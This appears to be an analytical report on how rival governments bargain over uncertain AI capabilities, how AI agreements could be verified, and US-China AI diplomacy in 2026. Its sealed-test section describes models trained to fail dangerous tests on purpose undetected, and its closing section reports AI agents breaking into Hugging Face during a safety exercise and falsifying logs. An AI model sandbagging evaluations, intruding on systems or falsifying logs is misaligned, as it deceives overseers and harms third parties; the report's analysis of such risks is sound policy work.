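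Pruet and colleagues thank 18 people for interviews, all of whom work or have worked at American institutions, so the interviews are better evidence of uncertainty in Washington than in Beijing. Pruet and colleagues consider the uncertainty unusual even for a new technology. Experts disagree about whether small groups could use AI to undermine states. They also disagree about the future of lasers and hypersonic missiles, but not about whether small groups could use those to undermine states.

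Many steps can lie between a task and its military effect, as in the hunt for missile submarines, one of their examples. An AI system might help scientists find a superconductor that works at higher temperatures. Engineers would then have to turn it into sensitive magnetic sensors, a navy would have to place these across large areas of ocean, and analysts would have to distinguish submarines from background noise. If each of the four steps had an even chance of success, the whole effort would have a one in 16 chance. But neither government could ignore that chance, because success could threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent.

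Small improvements in a model can also have sudden effects. Pruet and colleagues describe military "traps", in which an attractive first move turns out badly several moves later. A system that plans slightly too few moves ahead falls into the trap, while a slightly better one avoids it and can set traps of its own. A government that sees steady progress in test scores might therefore not expect a jump in military value.

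Evidence from ordinary work suggests that test scores overstate what models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in the companies' real research than in benchmarks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. A military campaign depends on judgment at least as much as this kind of work does, and it also faces an enemy trying to make it fail.

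A's chance of winning also depends on what B has, which A cannot find out by testing its own model. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years when it was discovered in 2023. B might likewise already have access to the networks that A's system relies on.

Some parts of national strength are easier to measure. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI output of a given quality a country's computers can sustain, and how quickly the government could redirect those computers in an emergency. These figures would help a government estimate how widely it could use a system, but not how well the system would work.

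### What the company knows

Governments test some models themselves. Britain tested Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI promised to test Astra with government agencies. But a company sees its systems earlier and in much more detail. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, though that figure comes from interviews and informal polls.

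Anthropic had not released the models behind these gains. A government that followed only its product launches would have missed them.

The company's public account was also more cautious than its private one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report called it plausible that AI was more than doubling that speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the company's mid-July models may already have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself.

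METR reports that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret the data, even though Anthropic had full access to it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

Before METR published its assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. A government might obtain these details privately, but it would then need people who could interpret them, and METR's specialists were still unsure after 11 weeks.

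If government B has spies inside the company, it may know more about A's AI than government A does, just as Stalin knew more about the atomic bomb than Truman did before Truman became president.

### Bargaining when nobody knows

Two governments can still reach a settlement if neither knows how strong A is. Suppose they again dispute a prize of 100, and war costs each of them 10. A's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, and both governments know only that. Both then treat it as 0.7. War is worth 60 to A and 20 to B, so they can agree on any settlement that gives A between 60 and 80.

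If A instead believes its chance of winning is 0.9 and B believes A's chance is 0.5, A demands at least 80 and B concedes at most 60, so they can't reach a settlement. They could disagree this way even after seeing the same evidence, for example if A's advisers trust the higher of two test scores and B's advisers trust the lower one. If B is right, war gets A only 40 on average, less than the 60 B would have conceded.

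If A instead underestimates its own AI, the two governments will settle rather than fight, but A may give up most of what its capability is worth. For example, if B's spies know that A's chance of winning a war is 0.9 while A's own government believes it is 0.5, B would concede up to 100 and A would accept as little as 40.

A private test can cause a war that shared ignorance would have avoided. Suppose B makes the final offer. If neither side knows A's strength, B offers 60 and A accepts. Now suppose A tests its system in secret, and B knows about the test but not the result. If A found that its chance of winning is 0.9, it will refuse anything below 80. If it found that its chance is 0.5, it will accept 40. B can offer 80 and keep 20 for certain. If it offers 40 instead, it keeps 60 half the time and gets nothing from a war the other half, an average of 30. B therefore offers 40, and the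 chance of war rises from zero to 50 per cent. A still gets 60 on average, while B's average falls from 40 to 30. In the race models, too, states that learned only their own strength created more danger than states that knew nothing.

A is still tempted to test its AI in secret. If B suspects nothing and offers 60, A can fight for an expected 80 if it proves strong and accept the 60 if it does not, for an average of 70. B should therefore expect a secret test, and A would find it hard to prove that it had not run one. Shared ignorance is especially unlikely to last with AI, because companies test their models constantly.

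If both governments could watch the test, they could reach a settlement whatever the result. A would get between 40 and 60 if it proved weak and between 80 and 100 if it proved strong. On average, though, neither government would do better than by settling before the test, and governments that dislike risk would prefer to settle first.

*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that this kind of uncertainty gives all states reason to cooperate, because none can be confident of winning an AI race. A state that did become confident might frighten its rival into extreme measures. But uncertainty encourages cooperation only if governments recognise their own ignorance, and the example with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5 shows what can happen if they don't. Pruet and colleagues also warn that uncertainty may have produced a "false stability", in which governments put off expensive preparations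 because nobody can show that they are necessary.

### Testing before use

A government has more reason to test a system first when it plans to use the system than when it plans to bargain. Suppose an operation against B would gain A 60 if A's system is strong and lose A 20 if it is weak, and A considers both equally likely. If A acts without testing, it gains 20 on average. A perfect test would let A cancel the operation if the system proved weak, which would raise the average gain to 30.

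But A's lead may end during the test, and then A would have nothing to gain from the operation. The table shows the value of testing first for the lengths of lead used earlier. Twenty-five days is the time between OpenAI's two announcements about Astra, and 11 weeks is the length of METR's study of Anthropic.

| Average length of the lead | Value after 25 days of testing | Value after 11 weeks of testing | Value without testing |
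|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 17 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 months | 24 | 14 | 20 |
| 6 months | 26 | 19 | 20 |
| 10 months | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| 24 months | 29 | 27 | 20 |

The shorter test is worthwhile if the lead lasts at least two and a half months on average, and the longer one if it lasts about seven.

The value of testing also depends on its accuracy. If the test gave the right answer only 80 per cent of the time, testing first would be worth 22 instead of 30, even if the lead were certain to last. Eleven weeks of testing would then not be worthwhile even with a two-year lead. METR's three estimates for Sol suggest that governments should not assume that tests are highly accurate.

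The argument for acting quickly also depends on A being able to withstand a failure. If A would lose 60 instead of 20 from a failed operation, it would gain nothing on average by acting without a test, and even the less accurate test would be worthwhile however short the lead. Between nuclear powers, a failed operation could cause far greater losses.

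## Whether a capability can be verified without giving it away

Suppose government A has tested its AI system and knows roughly what the system can do. To convince government B, A has to let B check, but a check thorough enough to convince B may also teach B how to copy the system or defend against it. Governments have faced the same problem with battleships, missiles and atomic bombs. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both sides would save money by doing so.

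### Enough to catch cheating, too little to help an attack

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring under a deal must catch violations well enough to deter the inspected state from cheating. It must also reveal so little else that the inspecting state would still rather keep the deal than attack.

In an illustrative example, A and B split a prize of 100 evenly, and A promises not to build an AI capability that would raise its chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.8. Building it would take 15 from A's payoff, and a war would again take 10 from each side's. If A builds it undetected, it can bargain for about 80, leaving it with 65. If B catches A in time, A ends up with 25. A therefore keeps its promise only if B has at least a 37.5 per cent chance of catching it. At that chance, breaking the promise gives A an average of 0.625 × 65 + 0.375 × 25 = 50, the same as keeping it.

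B's satellites and spies give it a 10 per cent chance of catching A cheating, so B asks for inspections. Suppose inspections would raise this chance to 40 per cent but also reveal weaknesses in A's defences. If that cut A's chance of winning a war to 45 per cent, B would expect 55 − 10 = 45 from attacking. This is less than the 50 it gets from the deal, so B would keep to the deal. But if the same inspections cut A's chance to 35 per cent, B would expect 65 − 10 = 55 from attacking. A can foresee this and will refuse the inspections. A might accept less intrusive inspections that catch cheating only 20 per cent of the time, but then it would cheat.

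In Coe and Vaynman's model, some deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether the inspected state was cheating. This would hold however much that state stood to gain by cheating, and even if the monitoring were imperfect.

The model also assumes that a state reveals its new strength as soon as it succeeds in arming, because it wants to use that strength in bargaining. A government with a secret AI capability might save it for a crisis instead. That would make cheating more attractive, so B might need better monitoring than the model implies.

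Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could easily see such large ships during the years it took to build them. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors. Britain's Admiralty objected that inspectors might discover how low some of its stocks of war material had fallen.

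Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but Saddam Hussein kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Inspections could also have exposed how he was protected. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened if inspections had posed no danger to Saddam. That is hard to establish, since the United States was also trying to overthrow him.

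The most useful precedent for AI is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed a sensor at a Soviet missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. An equivalent for AI would show B whether A had broken a limit, but not how A's models worked.

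### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 a group of American consultants that included Robert Oppenheimer proposed controls for atomic energy in *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They had first looked for a system of inspection, but decided that inspectors could not reliably enforce a ban on bombs while governments still ran their own atomic industries.

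The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and the plants that produced material for bombs. Any such mine or plant in national hands would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The plan required the United States to share what it knew. Oppenheimer and the other consultants who drafted it acknowledged that sharing any of this knowledge could speed up a rival's bomb programme, so they wanted the United States to release it in stages.

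Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, added punishments that no country could veto and presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning atomic weapons first and discussing enforcement afterwards. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Gromyko's proposal required the United States to disarm before it could check on the Soviet Union, and Baruch's required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs.

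Inspection was only one obstacle, and perhaps not the main one, though Time magazine later summed up the Soviet objection as a claim that inspection was incompatible with national security. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection bodies in November 1946, though he wanted them under the Security Council, where he had a veto. He was also building a bomb as fast as he could, and Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its policies without outside control.

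Both sides also used offers of inspection for other purposes. In a 1946 telegram published by the Department of State, an American official suggested offering inspection of all weapons, partly because a Soviet refusal would embarrass Moscow. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that historians see Gromyko's proposal as propaganda, and perhaps also as a way to learn about the American programme. Better monitoring technology would have removed one obstacle to the Baruch Plan but could not have made either government want an agreement.

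### What inspectors could check in AI

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that a government needs large, visible plants to make these materials, whereas it can assemble a bomb in a small laboratory. Most proposals for verifying AI likewise start with the chips. The table lists the main things B could check and the drawbacks of each.

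| What B checks | What B can learn | What B can miss | What A may give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power supply | How much computing A can do | Hidden chips, and what the known ones are running | The size and weak points of its computing network |
| Records of training runs | Whether declared runs stayed within a limit | Undeclared runs and better algorithms | The pace and methods of its research |
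| Tests on a sealed copy of a model | How that model performed on agreed tests | Better models, and deliberate failure | The model itself, if the seal fails |
| A model opened to outside evaluators | What the model can do with skilled users | Models that A does not show them | Whatever else the evaluators see |
| Intelligence from satellites, spies and informants | Undeclared sites and projects | Anything A hides well | Nothing beyond what B can find for itself |

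In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that governments could start inspecting chips immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Governments could also check a chip's location remotely by having it answer signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply shows roughly how far the chip is from that server. This would spare the inspected government the visits, but someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

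Scher and Thiergart would track chips through the supply chain rather than search for secret data centres, because developers can increasingly spread one training run across many sites. They also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. Informants can report on almost anything, including a better model that A has not declared, but a cheating government will try to silence them.

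Even a narrow check can reveal a lot when combined with other evidence. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and warns that B could compare A's reports on chip use with satellite images, power consumption, hiring and publications. B might then work out when A's next model would be ready, or how quickly A could mobilise its computers in a war. B could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Progress in AI therefore makes monitoring more effective but also gives A more reason to refuse it.

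A neutral inspector could avoid this problem by telling B only whether A had complied. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to report violations and keep out spies, and the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq to spy will make that trust harder to build. A company can limit what even a friendly evaluator publishes, as Anthropic did with METR, and a government would presumably be stricter with a rival's experts.

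### Checking what the chips did

Suppose governments A and B ban training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and A declares a data centre with 100,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours. The data centre provides 876 million chip-hours a year. To prove that it had no capacity left for a forbidden run, A has to account for more than 92 per cent of those chip-hours.

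In what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", A keeps a register of what its chips did, and B checks a sample by rerunning those jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. If A disguised a forbidden run as 300 ordinary jobs, and B repeated a random 1 per cent of all jobs, B would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 300. A would have to reveal only a small part of its work. But repeating a job on AI chips does not always give exactly the same result, so B could mistake an honest record for a false one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers ways to control this randomness.

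Other methods reveal even less. A could divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the equipment but not the code. A could also attach to each chip a secure processor that compares the contents of the chip's memory with the declared job. A protective enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

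Few of these tools were ready when Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024. Governments could already count chips and install cameras, and could limit the connections with small changes to existing technology. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years. Most of the other methods needed years of research, and nobody had a data centre that rival governments trusted. In August 2026 Daley still regarded it as conjecture that monitors could separate evidence of compliance from a state's other secrets.

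Several imperfect checks may be enough if A cannot defeat them all in the same way. If six independent checks each caught a violation 30 per cent of the time, at least one would catch it 88 per cent of the time. But if several of them relied on the same type of chip, A could defeat those checks together by tampering with that chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds that researchers have proposed many methods but paid less attention to how to combine them without creating new weaknesses.

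### Why a limit on computing loosens every year

All these checks measure what goes into a model, but governments care about what the finished model can do. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations can train a more capable model. If training becomes three to six times as efficient each year, then next year a verified limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would permit a model as capable as one that takes 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train this year.

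The same progress makes cheating easier. In the example above, about 8,000 undeclared chips could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year. The table shows how few chips A would need later to train an equally capable model in the same time.

| Years after the agreement | Operations needed today to match what the limit permits | Hidden chips needed to match a model trained today with 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
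|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 8,000 |
| 1 | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1,300 to 2,600 |
| 2 | 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 220 to 880 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> to 2.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 40 to 290 |

These figures hold only if progress continues at the same rate and chips get no faster. If chips also improve, A would need even fewer of them. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall by two-thirds every year.

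A and B could lower the limit each year to keep capability constant. After one year it would have to fall to between 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and after three years the high and low estimates would differ by a factor of eight. The governments would probably disagree about which to use. A might also have made a discovery that B did not know about. To prove that its algorithms were no better than B assumed, A would have to show B its most valuable research.

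A model can also improve without a new training run, for example by using more computing power to reason when people use it. A state that steals a finished model does not have to train it. Daley still thinks that large training runs are worth monitoring for now as a source of warning, though not as a measure of capability, because they are visible and produce evidence before the model is finished.

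### Testing a sealed copy

B could test the model itself instead of relying on inputs. The procedure below combines a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, with methods that Scher and Thiergart describe.

1. A and B agree on the type of test, the tools the model may use and the results that both will see, such as one score for each test.
2. A gives B the fingerprint of its model. Any change to the model would change the fingerprint, but B cannot reconstruct the model from it.
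3. Engineers from both countries examine the computers in a facility that both trust, and A loads an encrypted copy of the model.
4. B supplies new questions of the agreed type. The computers confirm the fingerprint and run the tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only software both sides have approved and hides the data from both.
5. Both sides receive the scores, and the engineers erase everything else.

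The fingerprint stops A from changing the model after seeing the questions, but it does not show that the model is A's best. If A wants to look weak, it can submit an old one. B could demand evidence that the fingerprint matches the model that A uses, but A might use several.

A could also train the model to fail dangerous tests on purpose, and OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that B might not notice. Even without such training, A could make the model look less capable by persuading B to test it with poor tools, since a change of tools alone can multiply a model's score.

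B could also cheat. It could hide a device in the computers to copy the model. Nvidia already sells chips with trusted execution environments, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced government. B could also choose tests that map the model's weaknesses, or ask for full answers and use them to train its own model. Releasing only the scores prevents B from training on the answers.

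The test may be secret too. If B wants to know whether A's system could break into B's power grid, a realistic test would include the software that runs the grid. A would learn a great deal from a copy of that software, so the sealed environment has to protect B's test as well as A's model.

### Proving a strength and proving a limit

A government that wants leverage has to prove that its AI can do something. This is much easier than proving that its AI can't exceed some limit, which is usually what it takes to reassure another government. To prove a capability, the government needs only one model that succeeds, and it has every reason to let that model do its best. To prove a limit, it has to show that no model anywhere in the country could do better, with any tools.

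Suppose state B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that state A has a powerful system. A powerful system passes a new test 90 per cent of the time unless A holds it back, and a weak one passes 5 per cent of the time. If A passes, B should raise its estimate to about 95 per cent. Now suppose A wants to look weak. With a powerful system, it could fail the test undetected 80 per cent of the time, and with a weak one it would always fail. If A fails, B should lower its estimate only from 50 per cent to about 44.

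Sealed tests are better suited to gaining leverage than to providing reassurance. They can stop the other government from copying the system, but it still learns that the system exists, which may be all it needs to start on countermeasures. Sealed tests are therefore of little help when a capability depends on surprise.

A government that wants to reassure another could combine a test with interviews, intelligence and limits on chips, so that any deception would have to succeed in several ways at once. Shoker and colleagues observe that states often resist security agreements that require much transparency about their capabilities. Partly for this reason, the researchers' confidence-building measures require less transparency.

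Even good evidence leaves some doubt, and politicians have to decide how much to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check that underground tremors were not secret nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. If there were 20 suspicious tremors a year and one was a nuclear test, three random inspections would have a 15 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 35 per cent chance. Neither figure is obviously enough. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

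Daley expects similar arguments over AI. Opponents of an agreement can always describe another way to cheat and demand more intrusive inspections, which the other side will refuse as spying. To make such disputes harder to manufacture, he suggests that the two countries test monitoring methods together before they negotiate a treaty. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades, and AI is developing too quickly to allow that much time. Monitors would also have to detect a forbidden training run while it was in progress, because once one country has trained and copied the model, the other may be unable to stop its use.

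## How rival governments have responded to disclosed AI capabilities

Daley wants the United States and China to test monitoring methods together, but so far the two governments have mostly talked. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and four attendees later described the meeting to the Los Angeles Times. The American delegation arrived with high hopes and warned about AI systems escaping human control. The Chinese officials dismissed this danger as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back.

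Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser under President Biden, said in 2026 that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The suspicion is easy to understand. A country that leads in AI would propose limits whether it thought AI was dangerous or merely wanted to keep its rival behind, so the rival learns little from the proposal. Sullivan also gave a simpler explanation, that Chinese leaders cared less about AGI than the Americans did, so the warnings seemed abstract to them.

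The talks may also have failed because the wrong people attended. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, by contrast, says that neither side sent institutions able to evaluate advanced models. In that case, the Chinese officials could not have judged the warning on its merits even if they had trusted the people who gave it.

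In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a government could let AI sort warnings of an incoming attack and still leave the decision to its leader. The Los Angeles Times describes the statement more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's, and that diplomats negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. Both leaders stated a rule they already favoured, and neither disclosed any capability by doing so.

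### What Anthropic revealed and what it withheld

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown software flaws, and that it would not release the model to the public. It shared the model through Project Glasswing, which helps selected organisations defend their systems against the attacks that Mythos makes possible. By July the project included 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

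The UK government's AI Security Institute published test results that gave other governments evidence beyond Anthropic's own claims. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in later tests. The apparent improvement is uncertain because there were so few attempts. If the true success rate were 45 per cent in both rounds, the results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

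Even the lower figure would worry a defender. An attacker that succeeds three times in ten and can try five times has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. In a real attack they might not be independent, because a defender who noticed the first failure could block later attempts.

Project Glasswing also weakened the capability that Anthropic had disclosed. When a software maker repairs a flaw that Mythos found, the repair protects Chinese users of the software as well as American ones. It also reduces what Axelrod and Iliev call the persistence of attacks that rely on the flaw, including any that American intelligence agencies were saving. A government that wanted to keep Mythos as a clandestine capability would have had good reason to stop the announcement.

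### Washington and Beijing in the spring of 2026

Sullivan had advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks with China, but the administration showed little interest. That changed within weeks of the Mythos announcement. Before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, American officials told the Los Angeles Times that they were exploring an emergency channel for AI, and that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted the discussions.

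Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* collects both sides' statements after the visit. Trump told Fox News that the United States was leading "by a lot" and that competitors could not easily agree on guardrails. Bessent called Mythos a "step function jump" and said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House had issued no matching statement when Asia Society published its analysis that summer.

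Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Some leaders of Chinese laboratories had said that they might never catch up, partly because they lacked computing power. In the race models, a competitor that learns it is hopelessly behind may stop trying to catch up by cutting safety. But China kept competing. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported that by September analysts placed China only slightly behind at the cutting edge. By then the United States was also accusing Chinese firms of large-scale distillation.

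The Americans could not be sure the Chinese despair was genuine. The Los Angeles Times notes that Beijing has often claimed to be behind in order to win concessions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, said many people in the American AI community could not believe China was uninterested in AGI. Some wondered whether it was hiding a programme in the mountains. The disclosure of Mythos thus gave Beijing some evidence of American strength without giving Washington comparable evidence about China.

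Chinese officials also worried about whether the United States could control its own models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by ThePrint, said the Chinese side had asked whether the United States regulated its most advanced AI enough. In the running example, by contrast, B fears only what A will do on purpose. If A's system might attack B by accident, A cannot reassure B just by proving that its intentions are peaceful.

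### The June suspension

The American government then made information about AI capabilities less public. An executive order in June set up a process in which companies can voluntarily give national security agencies up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release, so that the agencies can test the models' hacking abilities. Asia Society reports that the benchmark is classified because publishing the thresholds could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. Officials also reportedly told the government's main testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being.

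On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse. Three days later the Commerce Department restricted access to both Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. The order was a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and required a licence for each transfer, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

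The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards. The company said the method had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

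Lutnick withdrew the controls within weeks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that the two models no longer needed a licence. He said in a letter described by DW that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks. Yet on 14 July MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the government still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic restricted the model under its agreement with the government after the formal controls ended.

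The suspension order restricted access to the models, not knowledge of them, since the world had already known about Mythos for two months. It may have made Anthropic's claims more credible in Beijing, because Washington appeared to take the models seriously enough to interrupt a leading company's business worldwide. But the order was issued without an interagency review, so it is weak evidence of what American agencies had concluded about the models. Asia Society suggests the order may also lead other countries to turn to Chinese open-source models, which Washington cannot switch off.

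### When a company holds the secret

The theories in the earlier sections treat A as a single government that chooses whether to disclose, but with Mythos a company made that choice. Whereas Truman could decide what to tell Stalin about the atomic bomb at Potsdam, from 7 April the US government could no longer keep the model's existence secret or time its disclosure for leverage.

A company also has different reasons to exaggerate. In Fearon's model, A overstates its strength to make B concede more. Anthropic wants to impress customers and investors whether or not China concedes anything, so Beijing has to allow for salesmanship in its claims. But Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview from the public, which a company with an unimpressive model would be less willing to do. The British tests were a further check by a body that was not selling the model, though Beijing might discount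 those results too because Britain is an American ally.

Commitments are harder to make when several actors share control. If the US government promised restraint, the Chinese government would have to ask whether every American laboratory would comply. A promise from Anthropic would not bind the US government, which showed in June that it could overrule the company within an afternoon. Competition also makes secrecy less reliable, because even if one company agreed to keep a capability secret, another might advertise something similar a few months later.

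The government can still restrict access and classify test results, and it may learn about a model before the public does. So the bargaining models still apply, but the government has to work with information its companies have already released.

### What the two governments say they agreed

On 20 September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi visited Washington days later, and each government published its own account. The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times quotes at length in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Straits Times quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's account in *What to expect from US-China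 AI safety talks*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Incident channel (September) | A channel for AI incidents | A channel for SI incidents |
| Name of the technology (September) | China "respects" the American wording | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" |
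| Testing of models (November) | Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices |
| Military use (November) | Xi said AI must always remain under human control | Bessent said the leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions |

The two governments agree most closely about the dialogue and the incident channel, which both put in writing, though in separate statements rather than a joint text signed by both leaders. They agreed in September to sign a memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House gave no date for opening the AI channel. It also did not specify which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share, as the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά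 ΤΝ* (2026) noted.

The November entries are less firm. Bessent's remark about testing, in a speech before the Shenzhen meeting, expressed a hope, not a commitment. The day after the meeting, he described a military agreement to CNBC (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first said humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI. Later in the interview, he said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The later wording would leave governments free to automate smaller operations.

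Xi's remarks do not show which version is right. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, without referring to military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by 28 November how the military understanding would work. Each government would also find it hard to tell whether a human had approved an attack by the other.

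Alongside these talks, Trump refused to share the technology. After the September summit he said that the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks this confidence makes it easier for Trump to approve safety talks.

A large lead that both sides recognise can make a race safer, but Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If Beijing does not accept Trump's estimate, his boast will not make the race safer and may instead confirm that Washington intends to stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

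### What an incident report reveals

An AI incident can reveal a capability that nobody had planned to disclose. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A rival government that reads about the incident learns that OpenAI's agents can work together, break into a real company and falsify logs, and that OpenAI's containment failed.

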